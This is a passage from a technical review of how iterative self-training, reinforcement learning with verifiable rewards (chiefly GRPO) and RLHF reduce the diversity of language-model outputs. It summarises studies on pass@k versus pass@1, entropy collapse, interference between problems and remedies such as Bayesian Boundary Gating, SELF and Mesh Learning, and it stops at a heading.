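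In tests, plain DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions. Adding an SFT term, −log π(y⁺) divided by the solution's length, fixed this. First-round accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. With the term, accuracy rose from an initial 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds.

The final model's samples still varied enough for majority voting to help. A majority vote among 32 samples reached 70.7% accuracy for the original model and 88.7% for the final one. For both models, voting removed more than a third of the errors made with a single greedy answer.

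### How the design affects variety

| Method | What the reward checks | Where each round's training starts | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Final answer | Base model | 1 solution |
| ReST | Reward-model score above a threshold | Previous model | None beyond the number sampled |
| ReST-EM | Final answer or unit tests | Base model | 10 solutions |
| Iterative DPO (Pang and colleagues) | Final answer | Previous model | 10 pairs |

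In all four, the newest model generates the next round's data. Restarting from the base model each round prevents the effects of overtraining from building up in the weights, but a narrow model still passes on its narrowness through the data it generates. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing to train the newest model, using the APPS programming problems. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems that they used to measure transfer rather than diversity.

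Limiting the number of correct solutions kept per problem mainly balances easy problems against hard ones. With 32 samples per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 10% of the time yields about three. Without a limit, the easy problem would get about nine times the weight of the hard one. A limit of ten reduces that to about three times.

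The limit also affects variety within a problem. Suppose three-quarters of the correct solutions use method A and the rest use method B. Ten solutions picked at random will all use A about 6% of the time, while a single random pick will use A 75% of the time. Greedy decoding may never produce B. DIVE, a later variant of the loop, selects examples for variety instead.

Outside data can also slow the narrowing, as the theory of repeated curation predicts. ReST keeps original examples that pass the threshold, and Pang and colleagues' human-written solutions serve a similar purpose. Iterative DPO has no fixed reference model to protect against narrowing.

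### How developers use these loops now

By 2025 and 2026, these loops had become parts of larger recipes, such as DeepSeek R1's. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends STaR's approach from ordinary reasoning steps to strategies for reasoning. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, describes iterative DPO in which either the current model's environment or a stronger teacher model helps produce the preference pairs.

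*ReST-RL* (2025) combines ReST-style sampling with either DPO or GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train models to write code. In one run with DPO, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 50.5% after the first round to 51.7% after the second. These scores come from greedy decoding, so they can't show whether the range of solutions changed.

### Accuracy and diversity over five rounds

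Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, compared iterative SFT, iterative DPO, and a loop that alternates between them. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In all three methods, the first of the five rounds was SFT on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the newest model wrote 50 answers per problem, and training continued from that model.

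All three loops raised pass@1. The table gives the best accuracy that each one reached on GSM8K.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 41.6% | 61.8% | 66.4% |
| Iterative SFT | 53.9% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Alternating | 52.9% | 72.8% | 73.3% |

The gains reached 8.8 points on CommonsenseQA but were at most 4.6 points on MBPP. Performance generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

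Wu and colleagues suggest using iterative SFT when the first-round model's average accuracy over many samples is 50% or below, and one of the loops with DPO when it is higher. The GSM8K results fit this rule, but the MBPP results do not, because iterative DPO gave all three models their best score even though each started below 45%.

They then used Mistral-7B to examine what the gains consisted of. They took the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, though they plotted the results as curves without listing the values. They conclude that later rounds mostly teach a model to select answers it could already produce.

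An earlier version of *Progress or Regress?* (2024) illustrates this with a problem about how many grams of crisps fit into the rest of a day's calorie allowance. In an early round, greedy decoding gave 1,050 grams, but random samples included the correct answer, 48, along with 120, 420 and 1,200.

The evidence is stronger for maths than for multiple choice, because 64 random guesses at a five-option question almost always include the right answer. The test also doesn't show that later models solve fewer problems when given many attempts, since only the first-round model was given that many.

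After each round, Wu and colleagues drew 50 samples per problem and measured their diversity in word sequences, in meaning and, for GSM8K, in the equations used. All three measures fell in all three loops, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more diversity in meaning than iterative SFT.

The fall in diversity among correct answers suggests that the loops did more than remove mistakes. However, the equation score divides the number of distinct equations by the total number, so it tends to fall as a model gets more answers right and the pool of correct solutions grows. The score for meaning does not have this problem because it averages over pairs of answers. A growing pool also cannot explain the fall among incorrect answers, which became fewer as accuracy rose.

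Wu and colleagues also took the models trained on GSM8K and tested them on harder algebra problems from MATH. Iterative SFT and the alternating loop lowered overall accuracy, while iterative DPO raised it. In all three cases, the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of five difficulty levels grew as a share of accuracy on the easiest level.

They interpret this as a gain on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the gap can widen without any loss on complex problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 75% to 78%. They suggest that falling diversity may limit transfer, but did not test this by holding diversity constant.

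In a further run on LLaMA-2-70B, the alternating loop again reduced diversity, but accuracy on the MATH problems rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's size, although this run also used a training method that updates only a small set of added weights.

### Narrowing during supervised fine-tuning

Some of the loss of diversity can come from supervised fine-tuning, before a model has trained on any of its own answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that pass@k falls during this stage while pass@1 rises, and that neither later reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restores pass@k.

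In their longer paper, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), they trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on ten passes through 30,000 rephrased maths problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. In 100 samples per problem from Gemma, the final answers, arithmetic steps and meanings all became less varied as training continued, until most of the probability lay on a single line of reasoning.

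This concentration makes a model almost always right or almost always wrong on a given problem, so pass@k can fall even as pass@1 rises.

Dang and colleagues then continued training from several Qwen checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. This fits the theory that, among equally rewarded answers, a KL penalty at best preserves the proportions left by SFT. However, averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint restored nearly all the lost pass@k, so the loss is not necessarily permanent.

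The effect was milder in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When it was trained on 114,000 questions with solutions written by DeepSeek R1, its pass@16 and pass@32 on a 2024 maths competition kept rising, though their growth slowed early.

Singh and colleagues found that after ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, although the gain was usually largest at k = 1. This may not conflict with Dang and colleagues' results. Singh and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, while Dang and colleagues followed pass@k throughout training, and a model can finish above its starting point but well below an earlier peak. ReST-EM also restarts from the base model each round and stops training when validation reward stops improving. These choices may limit overtraining, but no experiment here isolates their effect.

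### Warning signs during a run

The most direct warning of lost diversity is that pass@k on held-out problems levels off or falls while pass@1 rises. Developers should measure both at several checkpoints within each round, using the same problems and sampling settings. If success rates on individual problems move towards 0% or 100%, extra attempts are becoming less useful.

The developer can detect trouble with little extra work by examining the samples that the loop already generates. If the number of training problems with at least one correct answer stops growing, the loop is no longer reaching new problems, even if accuracy keeps rising on those it can already solve. In iterative DPO, a shortage of wrong answers also leaves fewer pairs to train on. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for their third and fourth rounds, hoping to get enough pairs. A shortage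 of wrong answers may simply reflect higher accuracy, so the developer should also check whether the correct solutions are becoming more alike, comparing the same number of them in each round.

Problems the model still fails need separate attention. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that the loss of diversity on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones during reinforcement learning on final answers. If 50 attempts at a hard problem used to give 20 different wrong answers and now give two, the model is exploring less, even though its score is still zero.

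Other signs point to overfitting or to flaws in the reward. Training accuracy may rise while test accuracy does not, as on APPS, or results may worsen on a related task left out of training. Answers may also grow longer each round. *AIPO* (2024) found that iterative preference training improved performance but strengthened this tendency. Someone should also read a sample of the solutions that passed, because a check of the final answer will not catch faulty reasoning, and the next round will train on it.

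## Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same pass-or-fail checks as most of the filtering loops, but it updates the model after each batch of answers and trains it on wrong answers as well as right ones. Developers apply it mainly to maths and code, where these checks are easy to automate. Most research on how RLVR affects diversity has used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO compares each answer with others sampled for the same problem.

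### One GRPO update

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages the results, which makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

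| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total push towards correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone correct answer gets the largest individual push, but the total push is greatest when the model gets half its answers right.

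If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this removes the training signal from exactly the problems on which a model most needs new reasoning. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong 92% of the time.

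When every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is exactly zero. This helps preserve diversity because it removes the random noise that can otherwise narrow the mix of correct answers, even after a model has become fully accurate. Any further drift on such a problem has to come from updates on other problems, which change the same parameters.

When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO gives every correct answer the same advantage. The model samples common correct answers more often, so GRPO reinforces them more and keeps the usual bias towards them.

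Developers often take several gradient steps on the same batch, and a clipping rule limits how much those steps change the model's token probabilities. With the common setting of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends once it reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. For a token that started at 50%, the incentive ends at 60%, while for one that started at 1%, it ends at only 1.2%.

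*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs that subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. A lone correct answer then gets +0.875 and each of two correct answers gets +0.75, so rare successes lose most of the extra weight that the division would give them.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many current recipes leave out the KL penalty. The five Nemotron runs, published in November 2026, use neither a KL term nor an entropy term, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the penalty to zero in its reasoning experiments. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty to avoid constraining learning, following two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero.

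Some papers keep the penalty. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), which trains models to use software tools, uses a small one, with a coefficient of 0.001. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps one, but replaces the reference model and restarts the optimiser when a long run becomes unstable. It did this in one run after the score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped.

Adding back a small penalty for moving away from the reference model may not restore diversity. With a coefficient of 0.001, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is a thousand times the penalty's weight, so the penalty barely restrains training. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty of this size to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The penalty should have had the opposite effect, and the formula for the optimum does not explain this result.

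### Entropy and performance

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly RLVR reduces a model's uncertainty. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths or code, sampling eight answers per problem. They used no KL penalty and discarded any group of eight answers that were all correct or all incorrect. They measured entropy as the average uncertainty about the next token, which is easier to calculate than the entropy over complete answers.

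Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and continued towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, those figures were 94% and 93%.

A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. At H = 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 37%, and at H = 0.1 it gives 48%. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy is b − a, or 50%, and the curve allows no further gain.

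Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve when applied to the same model, which suggests that the curve's constants depend more on the model and data than on the algorithm.

To explain the fall in entropy, they derived how a single update changes it. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. The change therefore depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. In their runs this covariance stayed mostly positive, meaning that tokens with high advantages tended to be already likely. Limiting the updates on tokens with the highest covariance kept entropy up and improved the results.

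The good fit does not prove that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, since training changes both at once. Entropy also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to exhausted entropy, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, and note that researchers using different models or training data from other sources saw different patterns. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model kept most of its diversity, so the loss of diversity is not a general rule.

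Low entropy can also make a model's confidence a poor guide to whether it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models that lost the most entropy were the worst calibrated.

### Does RLVR add ability?

If training mostly makes likely answers more likely, it may never teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with RLVR-trained versions at up to 1,024 samples per problem, across several model families and tasks in maths, code and visual reasoning.

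The trained models solved more problems with one or a few samples per problem, but the base models matched and then passed them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved with one sample (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) fell steadily.

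Success rates on individual problems explain the crossing. After training, the model solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer of them only 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. As further evidence, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to a trained model's answers. It was about as high as the probability of the base model's own more typical answers. This test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

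They also compared the trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256 to estimate how much of the base model's potential RLVR had realised. Across six algorithms, the trained model remained about 43 points lower. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1 scored higher than its base model at every k, so imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Raising the number of samples per problem during RLVR from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

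Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Spreading probability more evenly over the next token does not bring back a line of reasoning that training has made very unlikely.

Whether a solution is "already present" also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, including proofs that it would not produce in a billion samples, so the claim has practical meaning only for a stated number of samples. A training method that raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten would have added a usable ability.

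#### Prolonged training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that long enough training can find strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. On this view, the studies that found a ceiling stopped training too early. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* attributes shrinking coverage to too little reinforcement learning and overly specialised pretraining.

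According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from longer training with ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increased the number of answers sampled instead of training for longer.

#### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k itself. With hundreds of attempts, a base model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

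One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with the DAPO recipe and used a smaller reasoning model to judge the solutions. On this stricter measure, the trained model did better than the original at every number of samples up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO can favour sound reasoning even when it rewards only correct answers. They assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, that groups are large, and that each group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, sound solutions are right 90% of the time, and flawed ones are right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 42%, and the average advantage is +0.97 for sound solutions and −0.24 for flawed ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

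The benefit holds only on average. In the same example, more than half of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of these gets the same positive advantage as a sound solution. The theorem also does not guarantee variety, because sound reasoning can become more common even as the model loses all but one sound method.

Lucky guesses cannot fully explain why base models overtake trained ones either. Yue and colleagues read the correct solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but base models also overtook trained ones on code, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

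#### Overtraining on solved problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) argues that RLVR does add ability, but that training too long on problems the model can already solve then hides the gain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty.

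For the first five epochs, accuracy rose on both the training problems and a held-out set. After that, training accuracy climbed from 69% to 77%, while held-out accuracy stayed at about 72%. By the end of the run, the model solved 64% of the training problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16% at the start.

The later epochs lowered pass@256 far more than they raised pass@1. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 37.3% at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

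If a model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within a trillionth of a percentage point of 100%, so further improvement on that problem can barely raise pass@256. Further training can still concentrate probability on the most common solutions, and this effect can extend to other problems.

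One success in eight does not guarantee that p is close to 1/8. On a problem with p = 0.001, the model will occasionally produce a correct answer in a group of eight, yet pass@256 is only 23%. Such cases are rare enough that the argument still holds for most problems with an observed success.

Yuan and colleagues then restricted training to problems with a particular number of correct answers among the eight samples. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on the hard benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct answers could lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the success rate.

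The rule that a model learns nothing from an all-wrong group does not apply here, because the experiment did not use GRPO's group average. It gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so the update made all eight sampled mistakes less likely and moved their probability to other answers. A model can therefore learn from wrong answers alone, although the update does not direct it towards the correct solution.

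Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Chance probably explains part of this movement. If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and the problem may then seem newly solvable in the next test. The experiment with restricted updates is better evidence of a real gain, because the total rose in that experiment.

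Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives each problem a weight according to how much further training on it could raise pass@k. The method has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to a problem and count the m correct ones.
2. Treat the unknown success probability p as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then update that belief using the count. The result is a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution.
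3. Average k(1 − p)^(k−1) over this distribution to get the weight.
4. Skip the problem if its weight is less than 1% of the total over all possible counts.

With n = 8 and k = 256, the weight is 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for one with a single success, so nearly all the training goes to unsolved problems. The experiments used a milder setting, k = 16, for which the same formula gives weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero, one, two and three successes. The method skips any problem with four or more.

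The table compares the gated method with the base model and with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method that uses the same rewards of +1 and −1.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, gated | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
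| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Gating mostly prevents the loss of pass@256 and does little to raise it above the base model's level. The exception is a ten-point gain on AIME 2025, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three problems. The gated runs also reduced the weight of positive rewards to 0.3 times the usual value, which separately helps preserve pass@k. With that technique alone, pass@256 was still below the base model's on three of the four benchmarks, so gating did contribute.

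The gated method is less accurate on single attempts. Ordinary GRPO reached a pass@1 of 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench, about two points more than the gated method on each. Stopping training early is a simpler compromise. For the runs with reduced positive rewards, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

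Yuan and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response. RLVR therefore partly teaches models how to present an answer, and some of the early gain in pass@1 may not come from better reasoning. Their experiments cover only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

The overtraining account is compatible with *ProRL*, because more training on unsolved problems is different from more training on solved ones. It also weakens the inference from Yue and colleagues' curves. A fall in total pass@256 shows that the model stopped solving more problems than it started solving, but it may still have started solving some.

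#### Where the ceiling applies

A model can learn to solve problems beyond its base model's ability when a teacher model supplies new reasoning, as in the comparison with DeepSeek R1's solutions. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues draw 256 samples per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They choose ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, briefly fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then run ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above that of the base models, compared with 0.5 points below for RLVR alone.

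The ceiling in these studies applies to particular open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and to particular sampling budgets. It is not a limit on what AI can do. By late 2026, AI systems were solving long-open problems in mathematics, but their developers have mostly not disclosed their training methods, so it is unclear from those results how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, a stronger base model or longer search.

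### Interference between problems

Nguyen and colleagues examine how training on one problem can damage performance on another. Suppose the model trains on answer y to problem x, and y′ is a correct answer to a different problem x′. For a small learning rate η,

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A,

where A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two answers' log-probability gradients. K is positive if the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. If K is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely, even though y′ is correct and training never touched x′.

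To track the net effect, they saved answers from the base model and measured their probability throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 40,000 maths problems. In the run they examined in detail, the saved correct answers became steadily less probable. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, although pass@1 kept rising.

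Pairs of checkpoints with larger drops in the probability of correct answers also had larger drops in pass@128. This supports the interference account, but the two measures are not independent, because a model that assigns lower probability to correct answers will usually produce fewer of them. A saved answer can also become less probable because the model now words the same argument differently.

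Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all". Most correct samples come from problems that the base model already solves often, so training mostly reinforces the solutions to those problems. This makes the model produce even fewer correct samples for problems it rarely solves.

The clearest example involves a method of solving problems rather than a single answer. Qwen2.5-Math solves some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, so the model gradually stopped using code during RLVR. But code had been more accurate on the Minerva test, so performance fell on the problems where the model used to write code.

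Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems the model fails to solve with greedy decoding, and uses a forward KL penalty to preserve the base model's behaviour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after SELF. Pass@1 was similar for the two methods, at 29.4% and 30.4%. Like the gating method, SELF avoids training on problems the model has already mastered.

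The same experiments include exceptions to the ceiling. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate with many samples from 81.8% to 84.8% on AIME 2024, but lowered it from 67.6% to 58.6% on AIME 2025. Whether RLVR narrows coverage can thus depend on the test as well as the training.

### When accuracy itself collapses

In all these studies, pass@k fell while pass@1 did not. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a later and more damaging failure, in which accuracy improves for a time and then drops abruptly. They observed it with GRPO, with its variants DAPO and GSPO, and with GRPO plus either a KL penalty or a related penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates on one strategy per problem until the model has too few strategies left.

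#### What counts as a strategy

They define a strategy by how solutions respond to training rather than by what they look like. For each pair of solutions to a problem, they calculate the dot product of the log-probability gradients, the same quantity that measures interference between problems. Two solutions are neighbours if this value is positive and updates on every other solution affect them in nearly the same way, within a tolerance ε. Solutions belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbours.

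To check whether this matches the ordinary meaning of the word, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the methods in correct solutions to MATH-500 problems. Solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than solutions that used different ones. With ε set to 0.05, the mathematical groups largely matched the labelled methods.

#### The three theorems

The first theorem states that if accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%, training will, with high probability, lead the model to use one strategy almost every time it answers a given problem. The theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and assumes many training and test problems from the same distribution. It also requires the learning rate, clipping range and answer length to differ greatly in scale. With a learning rate of one in a million, for example, answers must be much longer than 100 tokens and much shorter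 than a million.

The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. For N test problems, the number must be at least of the order of

m × N^(accuracy − γ),

where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, and γ limits how often a solution to one problem gives the right answer to another. The theorem assumes that γ is small, so answers must be varied, and that every strategy starts with a reasonable share of the probability.

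Huang, Xu and Li argue that the two results eventually conflict. Reducing m strategies to one removes about log m of entropy, and they calculate that a run cannot lose that much and stay accurate. But this limit holds only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show when accuracy will fall or by how much. They also expect some runs to escape, because the first theorem holds only with high probability. In the overtraining study, accuracy levelled off over 20 epochs without crashing.

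The third theorem shows that, with a KL or JS penalty, the optimum still puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to the penalty's weight. This agrees with the earlier formula for the odds between two outputs, in which large differences in reward outweigh a weak penalty.

#### A warning index

Tracking strategies directly would be too expensive during training, so Huang, Xu and Li propose a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For a group of G answers,

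MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²,

where vᵢ is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. If the gradients are unrelated, their cross terms vanish and the index is 1. If all of them are identical, it equals G, which would be 16 in their experiments.

The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for two models that had not yet undergone RLVR. During GRPO training, the index crossed this threshold early, then surged shortly before accuracy collapsed. The first crossing is therefore a sign that strategies are starting to concentrate, but it poorly predicts how soon accuracy will collapse. Developers using other models would need to recalibrate the threshold.

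#### Mesh Learning

The remedy combines varied prompts with a balancing term. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short prompts for each problem, each suggesting a different method but containing no calculations or answers. The model being trained then samples solutions under each prompt. The balancing term compares how much more probable each method's correct solutions have become since training began. It slows the methods whose probability is rising fastest and boosts those that lag, without opposing a rise shared by all four. After training, the model generates its own method suggestions, without outside prompts.

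The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over four attempts. The middle column shows the best result among the five RLVR recipes on each benchmark, without the method prompts.

| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Best standard recipe | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 13.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

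The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, between 1.6 and 3.4 points. At 128 attempts, Mesh Learning led the other methods on AIME 2026 by 32.6 points with Qwen3-4B and by 6.9 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also improved Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's score to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for DAPO.

Adding the method prompts to the standard recipes without the balancing term brought little or no improvement. The hints from a stronger model therefore do not explain the gains by themselves, and balancing the methods appears to be necessary. The balancing term was not tested without the prompts, so its separate effect is unknown.

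GPQA is an exception to the theory of collapse. Its questions have only four possible answers, so a solution to one question often gives the right letter for another, and the second theorem does not apply. A model can therefore concentrate on one strategy without its accuracy collapsing, which makes multiple-choice tests poorly suited to detecting this failure.

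## Helpfulness, preference and constitutional training

Developers cannot use an answer key to check whether advice is helpful or a poem is good, as they can with a maths problem, so they usually base the reward on people's preferences or on another model's judgement of which response is better. Lambert describes this part of training as mostly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Requests of this kind tend to have many acceptable responses, so training can remove more useful variety than it can in maths.

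### The three steps of RLHF

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Fine-tune the base model on high-quality example responses.
2. Have this SFT model write two responses to each prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to their choices.
3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

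The first step scores nothing. The model imitates the examples, so a narrow set of examples tends to produce a narrow model.

The second step scores one response against another using the Bradley–Terry model, as DPO does. This model predicts that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The developer fits a separate reward model that makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. If 60% of people choose the first response, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and if 90% choose it, the gap is about 2.2.

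Training on human preferences can eliminate variety in two ways. People compare only responses that the SFT model produces, so the reward model must extrapolate to score styles that rarely appear. The reward model also gives each response a single score, which doesn't record who liked it.

In the third step, the reward model scores each response separately, and training maximises that score minus the KL penalty. This reward is graded and depends only on quality, so the earlier result about unequal rewards applies, and small gaps in score can become large differences in probability.

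### When people disagree

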